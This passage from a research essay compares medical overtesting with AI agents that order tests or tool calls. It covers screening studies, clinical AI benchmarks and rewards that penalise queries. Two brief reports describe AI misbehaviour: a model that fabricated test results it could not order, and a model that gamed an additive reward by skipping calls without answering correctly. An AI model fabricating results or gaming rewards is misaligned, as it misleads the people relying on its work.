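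*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that the rate of diagnosis more than doubled between 2006 and 2012 and then fell by almost half by 2015, while mortality hardly changed. Deaths should have fallen sharply if these scans had been catching dangerous cancers early. People with high incomes had more screening, diagnoses and surgical complications, which can last a lifetime. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, reported that 11% of patients who had surgery developed a disorder of the glands that regulate calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

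There is some evidence on the other side. *Decreasing trends* reports that thyroid cancer deaths began to fall in the early 2000s, so earlier detection may have helped some people. It also shows that diagnoses began to fall in 2012, two years before the public debate about overdiagnosis that is often credited with the drop. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that mortality from the disease was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, which could mean that doctors had begun to overlook dangerous tumours. But that study followed only diagnosed patients, 434,228 of them. Once doctors stop diagnosing the most harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, and mortality among them can rise without any additional deaths.

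Good's theorem, under which a free observation never hurts an ideal agent, assumes that the agent can ignore what it sees. A Korean doctor who found a tiny tumour could in principle have left it alone, but few patients or doctors will ignore a result that contains the word "cancer". The scan was therefore harmful even though it was cheap and usually right.

### Scans for lung clots

A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually by a blood clot. It can kill within hours, and its symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, have many other causes. Emergency doctors look for it with a CT scan. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) examines 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered the scan in 3.8% of visits, and 6.9% of the scans found a clot. The 10% of doctors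 who scanned least scanned 1.7% of their patients, while the 10% who scanned most scanned 8.2%. Doctors who scanned more found clots in a smaller share of their scans, which suggests that they were scanning lower-risk patients rather than simply seeing sicker ones.

The study uses this pattern to estimate each doctor's testing threshold, the lowest chance of a positive scan at which the doctor still orders one. The estimate comes from the patients who were least likely to test positive among those the doctor scanned. If 3% of those borderline scans are positive, the doctor's threshold is about 3%.

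To judge whether a threshold is too low, Abaluck and colleagues put a value on each result. The scan costs $300, detects 83% of clots and wrongly reports one in 4% of patients who have none. Treating a real clot is worth $25,000, because it reduces the risk of death by 2.5 percentage points and the study values a life in this elderly group at $1 million. Treating anyone, with or without a clot, costs $2,800 in money and the equivalent of $1,700 in harm, mainly from bleeding. If p is the patient's chance of having a clot, these figures give the scan an expected net benefit of

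25,000 × 0.83p − 4,500 × (0.83p + 0.04(1 − p)) − 300 = 17,195p − 480.

The scan is worth its price when p is above 2.8%. At p = 2.8%, 6.2% of scans would be positive. The average doctor's threshold was a positive rate of 5.6%, and 84% of doctors had thresholds below 6.2%.

If the scan were free instead of costing 300, the break-even chance of a clot would fall to 1.05%, not to zero. Below that point, even a free scan does more harm than good because doctors treat nearly everyone who tests positive. If a patient's chance of a clot is 1%, a positive scan raises it to only 17%. Treatment is worthwhile only from 18%, so an ideal doctor would send the patient home untreated.

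The estimate of overuse depends heavily on the false-positive rate, for which the researchers found only one study. At a rate of 3%, 67% of doctors overtest, but that share would fall to 10% if there were no false positives. Many doctors behave as if there were none. The doctors who order the scan aren't paid for it, so fee-for-service income can't directly explain their decisions.

Scanning the wrong patients turned out to be a larger problem than scanning too many:

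| Patient group | Scanned | Clot found, among those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital within the past 30 days | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Not in hospital recently | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| History of prostate cancer | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| No prostate cancer | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Chronic lung disease | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| No chronic lung disease | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Black patients | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Other patients | 3.9% | 6.8% |

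Doctors gave too little weight to risk factors in the patient's history, such as a recent hospital stay, and too much to breathing trouble that an existing lung disease could explain. Raising every low testing threshold to 6.2% in a simulation halved the number of scans and increased their net benefit by 60%. In a second simulation, doctors kept their own thresholds but weighed the risk factors correctly. The number of scans rose slightly, to 4.3% of visits, and their net benefit more than tripled. The loss from overtesting in this sample was $8.1 million, compared with $35.9 million from poor targeting.

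These simulations rely on a statistical model of patients who did not get a scan. The model assumes that a scan is worthwhile only if it finds a clot. That assumption is reasonable for this scan but not for tests whose negative results rule out a treatment.

### Tests for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) looked more directly at patients whom doctors did not test. They trained a machine-learning model on a large hospital's emergency department records to predict which patients had a blocked heart artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whether to order a stress test or a catheterization (threading a tube into the heart's arteries).

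Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and these tests seldom led to useful treatment. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. They might have had good reasons based on information the model lacked, since they saw the patients in person. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the untested high-risk patients. Their rates of heart attacks, other serious heart problems and death were too high for the doctors' decisions to have been sound.

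A natural experiment supports this reading. Emergency departments test more on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift. Arriving on a shift with more testing brought no measurable benefit for patients as a whole, but it reduced deaths among those at high risk. Someone who looked only at the average patient would have concluded that extra testing was useless and could have recommended cuts that would lead to more deaths.

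Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute doctors' tendency to test both too much and too little to errors of judgement. Doctors used too simple a model of risk and relied too much on conspicuous symptoms such as chest pain. Incentives alone don't easily explain the pattern. If insurance and fees were the whole problem, doctors would test everyone above a risk threshold that was too low, and no high-risk patient would go untested. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B similarly searched both too much and too little.

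### Making patients pay

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment is still the main randomized evidence on how charging patients affects their use of care. Between 1974 and 1982, it randomly assigned about 2,000 American families to insurance plans. Some paid nothing for care, while others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill up to a yearly limit. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) found that families on the 95% plan spent 31% less than those with free care.

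Lohr, Brook and colleagues (1986), in *Use of Medical Care in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment*, sorted care by how effective doctors considered it for the patient's condition. Cost-sharing reduced highly effective care about as much as care that rarely works. The average participant's health did not measurably suffer, so much of the lost care must have had little value at the margin, whatever its category. Poor participants with high blood pressure were an exception and did better when care was free.

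Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues (2017) found much the same thing 30 years later in *What Does a Deductible Do?* A large company moved all its employees from a plan with free care to one with a high deductible, the amount a patient must pay each year before insurance begins to contribute. Health spending fell by 11.8 to 13.8% because employees used less care. They cut back on preventive services as well as on scans that were probably wasteful. They did not find cheaper providers, even after two years.

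The employees also responded to the immediate charge for care rather than to its effect on what they would pay over the year. Someone with a serious illness will pass the deductible every year, so a test in January hardly changes what that person pays by December. Yet employees who had not yet reached the deductible cut their spending by 42%, even after the researchers accounted for what the care would cost them by the end of the year. An agent with a yearly or monthly budget could make the same mistake, skipping a valuable query because of its immediate charge when the total would be the same in the end.

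### Changing what doctors see

A price might work better if it were shown to the person who understands the test. Hospitals have tried showing doctors the fee for each laboratory test on the order screen. In *Impact of Providing Fee Data on Laboratory Test Ordering*, Feldman, Shihab and colleagues (2013) randomly chose which of 61 tests would display a fee at one hospital. Orders for tests with a displayed fee fell by about 9%, while orders for the others rose by about 6%. In *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*, Sedrak, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea in a larger trial at three Philadelphia hospitals. Across more than 140,000 hospital stays, displaying fees did not significantly change the number of tests.

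The larger trial deserves more weight. Doctors can ignore a displayed fee because nothing happens to them if they order the test anyway. Language models given a price in the prompt were in much the same position, and most of them also responded weakly.

Lists of tests to avoid have had limited success as well. In 2012, a foundation of the American Board of Internal Medicine launched the Choosing Wisely campaign, which persuaded medical societies to publish such lists. Nine years later, BenefitsPRO judged that the campaign had raised awareness but reductions in low-value care were "modest at best". The lists include tests before cataract surgery, and the veterans' hospitals that tested almost half of their cataract patients had already received the guidance.

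Changes to the ordering process have done better. In *The Effect of Defaults in an Electronic Health Record*, Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013) gave clinicians the same simulated cases with different order forms, and the clinicians ordered more tests when the form had them ticked in advance. In *Effect of Introducing a Default Order in the Electronic Medical Record*, Sharma, Guttmann and colleagues (2019) tested removing a default in the care of real cancer patients. Doctors had often ordered daily scans during short courses of radiotherapy meant to relieve symptoms. When the standard order no longer included daily scans, the share of courses with them fell by about half, although doctors could still request them.

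Feedback has a smaller effect. O'Connor, Glasziou and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of an Individualized Audit and Feedback Intervention*, studied 3,819 Australian general practitioners who ordered unusually many scans of joints and backs. Those who received letters comparing them with their peers ordered 27.7 scans per 1,000 consultations over the next year, against 30.4 for those who did not. The trial did not assess whether the avoided scans would have been unnecessary.

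The largest reduction came from a programme that combined several measures. 2 Minute Medicine summarizes a study in which the share of patients who had visits, X-rays, laboratory tests and ECGs before cataract surgery fell from roughly 85–95% to 20–40%. Most of the reductions lasted at least a year. The study was not randomized and could not separate the effects of the programme's parts. Routine tests before cataract surgery were also easy to cut, because they are wasteful for almost everyone and doctors don't need fine judgement to omit them.

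Changing what hospitals are paid for can shift waste instead of reducing it. Under diagnosis-related payment, a hospital receives a fixed sum for each admission, so it earns nothing from extra tests during a stay but does earn more from extra admissions. *DRG payment, financial signals, and low-value hospitalizations in China* examined about 250,000 admissions under such a scheme. Low-value admissions rose from 3.45% of the total in 2022 to 6.09% in 2024, and by then four fifths of them consisted mainly of check-ups. These figures don't prove that the payment scheme caused the increase. Kim and Fendrick expect that if Medicare stops paying for low-value services, doctors could evade the rule by relabeling them, for example by recording a head scan for fainting as a head scan for a fall.

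### What medicine suggests about a flat charge

Cost-sharing in the RAND experiment resembles a fixed penalty per query, because both discourage every test, whether or not it is useful. Either one improves decisions only if the person or agent subject to it can tell useful tests from useless ones.

Charging an agent for queries can lower their net value if it can't tell which ones are useful. Suppose an agent can make 100 queries that each cost 2. Half are worth 10 and half are worth nothing. If the reward doesn't include this cost, the agent makes them all, for a net value of 500 − 200 = 300. A charge of 2 per query should lead it to drop the 50 worthless ones, raising the net value to 500 − 100 = 400. But if the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, and its estimates for both are spread evenly between 0 and 10, it drops the 20 queries it rates below 2, ten of each kind. The net value is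 then 400 − 160 = 240, which is lower than with no charge.

Doctors are somewhere between these extremes. In the lung-clot study, a higher threshold would have addressed only the $8.1 million lost to overtesting and left most of the $35.9 million lost to poor targeting. It would also have led doctors who already tested too little to test even less. The heart-attack study suggests the same danger for high-risk patients who go untested.

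A flat charge also ignores differences between tests. The ECG before cataract surgery cost about $50 and may have led to $565 of further care, so a charge equal to the bill would have covered less than a tenth of the total. MedPAC has moved away from a uniform charge on patients and, according to *MedPAC June 2026 Report to Congress Detailed Summary* (2026), favours lower cost-sharing for high-value care but not for low-value services. That requires somebody to decide in advance which services are high-value. This is easy for a cataract patient's ECG, but the value of a CT scan for a clot depends on the patient.

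Trained agents learn differently from patients and doctors. Patients who skip a test because of its price rarely discover whether it would have helped, and doctors often never hear about the diagnosis they missed. A model in training receives a reward for every one of thousands of rollouts, including those in which it made no query, so it can learn which queries to drop. The flat penalty that Zeng and colleagues applied to their mathematics model removed most of its calls with little loss of accuracy, a far more selective cut than the RAND families made. But this feedback was available only because the developers knew the right answers. An agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of task after training has to judge the value of a query without it, as a patient does.

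Some causes of overtesting in medicine have no counterpart in an agent. An agent earns no fee for a query, and nobody can sue it, though they can sue its developer. Developers can also change an agent's reward directly, while a government must negotiate with hospitals, insurers and patients to change doctors' incentives. Language models don't necessarily share doctors' tendency to overtest. *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders* (Zayed, Frans and Delvaux, 2025) asked GPT-4o to order laboratory tests for 15 simulated patients. The model left out about half of the tests that a panel of experts wanted.

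## AI systems that order medical tests

GPT-4o ordered too few tests in Zayed and colleagues' study, but language models can also order too many. In 2024, Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended scans, antibiotics and hospital admission too readily for emergency patients. More recent experiments let a model order tests one at a time, as a doctor does, and some charge the model for each test.

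### Turning a case report into a sequence of choices

A published case report gives the symptoms, test results and diagnosis together, so a model that reads it has no tests left to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes SDBench, a Microsoft benchmark that holds this information back. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, and then commits to one diagnosis.

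A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. It refuses vague orders such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. A third model, the judge, compares the diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because both diagnoses would lead to largely the same treatment.

A visit costs $300 and can include any number of questions at no extra charge. It ends when the doctor or model orders a test, and returning to the patient afterward costs another $300. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

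| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems worked on all 304. The difference in cases doesn't explain the gap between physicians and AI systems, since the AI systems did at least as well on those 56. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate of the unaided models and also the most expensive. Weaker models often spent less because they considered fewer diseases and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

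### How MAI-DxO reduces the bill

MAI-DxO, also from Microsoft, is a program that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and another proposes up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth suggests cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

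In the version with a budget, a separate call to the model estimates the cost so far and the price of each proposed test before the panel orders anything. The panel can then cancel tests.

Stating a price had little effect on most of the language models and hospital doctors in earlier experiments. It may have worked better here because the panel also had a spending limit and a separate step for reconsidering each order. But the version without a budget or price estimates already cost $3,115 less per case than o3 alone, which was more than half of the total saving. The budget saved a further $2,339.

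One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Unaided, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted blood test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795. Nori and colleagues write that unaided o3 "seemed to lack a theory of information value."

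However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to o3, because its prompt did not mention cost and instructed it to ask for enough tests to reach a diagnosis. Simply asking it to economize might have achieved part of the saving.

SDBench also doesn't specify how much a correct diagnosis is worth. Removing the budget raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points (about six of the 304 cases), which could be due to chance. If the gain is real, each additional correct diagnosis cost about $117,000. That might be worth paying to find a curable cancer but not to name a disease that has no treatment.

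### Problems with the comparison

The journal selects its cases for difficulty, and every patient in them has a disease. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the systems would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Overtesting is so costly because it sets off cascades of follow-up care, which often begin with healthy people. A system that performs well on SDBench might order far too many tests in an ordinary clinic, where most patients don't have a rare disease.

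The physicians were all generalists, and they could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the published cases are online. In ordinary practice they could have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. The 19.9% therefore measures what a generalist can do alone and from memory on cases chosen to be hard, though even the best physician reached only 41%.

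When the case report does not include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. An early version replied "Not Available" instead, which was a clue that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, real and invented, flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none revealed the diagnosis. But they had no way to know what the real patient's missing results would have been. The gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis, so its invented results may contain fewer of the stray abnormalities that mislead doctors. In that case, an unnecessary test on SDBench wastes its fee but does less harm than it might in a hospital.

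The prices don't account for the risk and discomfort of a test or the wait for its result. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and use money as a rough substitute, but it is a poor one for some common scans. At one Boston hospital in 2025, a CT scan cost $1,306, an ultrasound $1,288 and an MRI $4,866, yet only the CT scan exposes the patient to radiation. An agent that considered only these prices would treat the CT scan and the ultrasound as almost interchangeable.

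### Putting test prices into the reward

Those prices come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which also supplied the patient records for MIMIC-CDM. Hager and colleagues introduced this dataset in 2024. It covers 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The best language model in the original study averaged 54.9% accuracy across the four diseases, and the models did worse than clinicians.

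MAI-DxO leaves the underlying model unchanged, but Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues trained a 7B model on these records (*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Their system, LA-CDM, has two agents that share weights. The hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads this and either orders a test or gives the diagnosis.

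Training alternates between three goals. The hypothesis agent learns from the correct diagnoses, then learns to calibrate its confidence. Its calibration reward is based on log(c) when it is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong, where c is its stated confidence as a fraction, so its expected reward is highest when c equals its true chance of being right. The decision agent receives a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one, minus the prices of its tests.

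The researchers scaled the prices so that ordering every test would cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. The listed prices add up to $9,890, so a correct diagnosis is in effect worth that amount. This figure depends on which tests are listed, not on the patient. Without the MRI, it would be $5,024.

| | Average accuracy over the four diseases | Cost of tests per patient |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
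| LA-CDM trained without prices | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| LA-CDM trained with prices | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Model given every recorded result | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Including prices in the reward reduced accuracy by one percentage point and spending by 9%, which brought the average bill to slightly less than the price of one CT scan. Training without prices still reduced spending by 6%, which is further evidence that free-information training doesn't always lead to more queries. Removing the hypothesis agent from the version trained without prices lowered its accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%.

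To check that the system responds to the penalties for individual tests, Bani-Harouni and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 10 for a complete blood count and between 0 and 1 for every other test. It then ordered the blood count for 2.5% of patients instead of 19.2%, and its diagnoses became somewhat less accurate. The reward can therefore discourage the system from ordering a particular test, including a useful one if the penalty is set too high.

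The records limit what such an agent can learn because they contain only tests that the hospital's doctors ordered. When the agent requests any other test, the reply is that the test is unavailable. The agent can therefore learn that a doctor ordered an unnecessary test, but not that the doctor missed a necessary one. The reply may also be a clue, as it was in the early version of SDBench, because it reveals that the doctors did not think the test worth ordering.

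### Learning from the gain in confidence

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, use the same records without prices. They first train one model to diagnose patients from complete information. They then use it to score each available test a for a patient whose known history is h and whose true disease is y:

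G(a) = log p(y | h, result of a) − log p(y | h).

A test that raises the probability of the true disease from 0.4 to 0.8 scores log 2, or about 0.69. A second model, the planner, is trained to choose tests with high scores. In use, the planner chooses without access to the true disease or the results of the tests it is choosing among, and the diagnostic model decides when there is enough evidence to stop.

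This method diagnosed 93.4% of patients correctly, close to the 94.2% achieved by a model that saw all the information. It used at most three steps and stopped after the first step more often than the alternatives. But each step covers a whole category (physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging), so one step can include several tests that LA-CDM orders separately.

A planner that chose categories at random still reached 84.8%, so most of the accuracy came from the diagnostic model. The trained planner scored 8.6 points higher, which is the benefit of choosing well. LA-CDM's comparable score, which counts every patient equally, is 84.1%, but the two systems use different base models and different lists of tests, so this doesn't show that LA-CDM chooses no better than chance.

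Like other measures of information gain, G can reward a test that would not change the diagnosis.

### Simulating a result before ordering the test

The system ACTMED needs no training on patient records. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, have a language model imagine what each test might show. For every available test, the model invents ten plausible results and estimates the probability of disease after each. If p is the probability before the test and q the probability after one of these results, the size of the change is

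KL = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

ACTMED averages this over the ten results and orders the test with the highest average. The method can divide the average by a cost term, but the experiments treated all tests as equally expensive. The system stops when no remaining test is likely to move the probability far enough towards 50%, where the diagnosis would change. This rule brings the method closer to a value-of-information calculation, but a 50% threshold is right only if missing a disease is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

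The researchers tested it on three small public datasets with a total of about 1,000 patients. The table gives accuracy with GPT-4o as the underlying model:

| | GPT-4o chooses three tests | ACTMED chooses three tests | All tests | ACTMED stopping early (average tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.6% (1.04) |
| Hepatitis C | 72.9% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 81.6% (2.27) |
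| Diabetes | 55.0% | 66.8% | 59.2% | 68.4% (1.69) |

On hepatitis C, ACTMED chose much better tests than GPT-4o did by itself. The diabetes result is less impressive than it looks, because about 35% of those patients had diabetes and predicting that nobody had it would be right about 65% of the time. GPT-4o also overestimated the risk of diabetes, and its average estimate rose from 0.58 after one test to 0.70 after five. Stopping early may therefore help partly because the overestimate grows with more tests.

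The simulated probabilities aren't always consistent either. In a worked example by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, a patient has a 20% chance of kidney disease. A high creatinine result would raise it to 65%, and a normal result would raise it to 22%. Bayes' rule doesn't allow both results to raise the probability, because the probability before a test must be a weighted average of the probabilities after it. ACTMED also depends on varied simulations. Llama-70B often generated the same result ten times, which hid the uncertainty that ACTMED has to measure. With this model, ACTMED's accuracy on hepatitis C was only 69.9%, compared with 79.3% when the model was given every test result.

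### Tests that the systems failed to order

A system can spend little on tests because it skipped some it needed. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) compared 34 systems on MIMIC-CDM in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*. They built one system from the models that had performed best at ordering tests, reading laboratory values and making diagnoses. They chose GPT-4o to order tests because it covered the highest number of recommended test categories per test ordered.

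The combined system was cheap to run but diagnosed only 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best system. It stopped ordering tests too early in 7.1% of cases, often before ordering the scan that a patient with pancreatitis needed. GPT-4o had diagnosed 76.5% of patients correctly when it did all three jobs itself, so its sparing use of tests was probably not the only cause of the lower accuracy. Splitting the work also meant that the model making the diagnosis was not allowed to order tests when evidence was missing. In 13.9% of cases it tried to order them anyway and then made up the results, compared with 0.4% for the best system.

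*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) measures how much accuracy models lose when they have to gather the evidence themselves. Its benchmark, VivaBench, uses 990 published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice of diagnosis was right in 69% of cases when it read the full record, but in only 35% when it had to ask for each finding. The other five models also lost accuracy. A language model sorted the failures by cause and attributed the largest group, 348, to unsuitable initial hypotheses, 291 to settling on a diagnosis too soon, and 90 to inadequate investigations. The models also ordered some obscure tests, including genetic ones, while missing relevant findings.

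Newer models have the same problem. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) tests 13 models on brain and spine imaging, using 191 cases in which physicians labelled each examination as essential, optional or unnecessary. Each model starts with only the patient's history, then requests examinations one at a time and receives the images. The diagnosis score ranges from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The last column counts cases in which the model requested every essential examination and reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis.

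| | Essential examinations requested | Optional share of fulfilled requests | Diagnosis score | Diagnosis with all essential evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 27.3% | 0.54 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.2% | 24.2% | 0.55 | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 24.5% | 0.43 | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 26.0% | 0.42 | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.5% | 17.5% | 0.35 | 3.1% |

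These five models were recent when the benchmark came out, though stronger ones have appeared since. The best four missed about a quarter of the essential examinations, and about a quarter of the examinations they received were optional. GPT-5.4 Mini had the smallest share of optional examinations, but it averaged only 1.5 requests per case and missed more than half of the examinations the physicians considered essential.

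Some optional examinations may be worth ordering, but the benchmark doesn't include prices, so it can't show which ones. The physicians also labelled the examinations after seeing the whole case, so some may seem essential only in hindsight.

Misreading scans hurt these models' diagnoses more than failing to order them. In a further experiment with several of the models, *DDx-TRACE* provided all the images at once, and the average diagnosis score rose only from 0.39 to 0.42. When the models again chose their own examinations but received an expert's written findings with the images, the average was 0.58.

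## Reward functions that charge for each query

The simplest way to give queries a price in training is to subtract a fixed charge c for each of the m queries in a rollout:

R = correct − c·m,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If c is the true price of a query relative to the value of a right answer, R is the net value of the rollout, and a model that maximizes it follows the value-of-information rule. Zeng and colleagues' charge of 0.05 per call, which applied only to correct answers, is a variant of this design.

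Many newer designs multiply instead:

R = correct × d(m),

where the discount d(m) is 1 when the model makes no queries and shrinks as m grows.

### When a cheap wrong answer wins

Suppose a question usually takes about ten searches to answer, and the model makes four attempts. The additive reward subtracts 0.1 per search. The multiplicative reward shrinks by 10% with each search, so d(m) = 0.9^m. The table also shows each reward minus the group's average, which determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely.

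| Rollout | Searches | Answer | Additive reward | Minus average | Multiplicative reward | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | wrong | 0 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.18 |
| B | 5 | wrong | −0.5 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.18 |
| C | 8 | correct | 0.2 | +0.33 | 0.43 | +0.25 |
| D | 12 | correct | −0.2 | −0.08 | 0.28 | +0.10 |

Under the additive reward, the wrong guess A scores higher than the correct answer D, so training encourages the guess and discourages the research. This happens whenever a correct rollout uses more than 1/c queries, which is ten in this case. Under the multiplicative reward, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

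Wang and colleagues' method, OTC, multiplies a rollout's score for correctness by a score for making few calls. They first tried adding the two scores, but the model learned to raise the second by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Suppose the second score is 1 for no calls and 0.5 for four calls, and a model is right 2% of the time when it guesses and 40% of the time after four calls. If the scores are added, its expected reward is 1.02 for guessing and 0.90 for making the calls. If they are multiplied, its expected reward is 0.02 for guessing and 0.20 for making the calls.

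But the additive reward should rank A above D if twelve searches cost more than the answer is worth. The ranking is a mistake only if the charge is set too high. With multiplication, B earns no less than A despite wasting five searches, so the model has no reason to stop early on a question it is going to get wrong. Such failures can use many searches. In *CARE-PO*, 15.6% of an untrained 9B model's attempts at GAIA tasks reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer.

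Multiplying the reward by a discount for each query also makes the value of another query depend on the relative increase in the chance of success, rather than the increase in percentage points. With a 10% discount, a search that raises the chance from 2% to 3% is worthwhile, but one that raises it from 90% to 99% is not, even though the second search adds nine times as many correct answers.

### OTC: comparison with the shortest correct rollout

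A discount that depends only on m is harsh on tasks that need many calls. OTC therefore compares each rollout with n, the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout that the model has produced for the same question. The discount is

- 1, if m = n = 0;
- cos(mπ / (2m + K)), if n = 0 and m > 0, where K is the cap on calls;
- sin(mπ / (m + n)), if n > 0.

If the shortest correct rollout used two calls, a correct rollout earns a reward of 1 with two calls, 0.87 with four and 0.71 with six. If the model has answered correctly without any calls and the cap is four, a correct rollout earns 0.87 with one call and 0.5 with four.

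Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two algorithms. One was GRPO. The other was PPO, an older method that judges a rollout against a learned prediction of its reward instead of against other rollouts. The PPO version has no group to supply n, so it uses the cosine formula throughout. The baseline is Search-R1, which makes searches free. The table gives exact-match accuracy, with searches per question in brackets:

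| | Natural Questions | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (PPO, no charge) | 44.9% (3.28) | 38.0% (3.74) |
| OTC with PPO | 44.6% (1.04) | 38.3% (1.46) |
| OTC with GRPO | 44.4% (0.99) | 36.6% (1.01) |

The PPO version removed 61 to 68% of the searches without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The later conference paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, leads with the 68% reduction. The reward may not account for the whole reduction, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary.

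The GRPO version of OTC sometimes searched too little. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions that it had not trained on, it made 0.78 searches per question, compared with Search-R1's 3.64, and accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The PPO version made 1.83 searches per question and got 39.1% right. In a preliminary test on mathematics, OTC reduced a 1.5B model's Python calls on AIME 2024 from 2.0 to 0.6 per problem, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

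Elsewhere, penalizing tool calls has coincided with higher accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains a model to check scientific claims against evidence such as charts. Adding an OTC term to its reward cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim and halved response length, while accuracy on two benchmarks rose by 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points.

### MASH: harsher penalties and varied starting data

When Gul and colleagues trained a 3B model with OTC on Natural Questions, it searched exactly once for every question, just as it did when searches carried no penalty. The incentive to skip that search was tiny. With their cap of five searches, one unnecessary search lowers the reward by only 10%. The model can answer about 26% of these questions from memory, so even if it identified them perfectly, skipping those searches would raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

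Their own method, MASH, tries harsher discounts. One is exponential, λ^(m−n), with λ = 0.5 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for the other datasets. Another, OTC-Strict, gives a rollout nothing if it searched and another rollout in the group found the answer without searching. The table compares the rewards for a correct rollout:

| Searches in shortest correct rollout | Searches in this rollout | OTC | Exponential (λ = 0.8) | OTC-Strict |
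|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

MASH also trains the model before reinforcement learning, in a step called a warm start. For each dataset, a 32B model wrote solutions to 1,000 questions, using zero, one or two searches for each, with the number chosen at random. The 3B model learned to imitate these solutions, about 35% of which gave wrong answers. The solutions were meant to show it a variety of search patterns. Because the number of searches was random, it did not indicate which questions needed a search.

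| Accuracy (searches per question) | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (Search-R1) | 57.31% (1.00) | 56.34% (3.00) | 45.39% (2.98) |
| OTC | 58.91% (1.00) | 44.76% (0.81) | 39.59% (1.57) |
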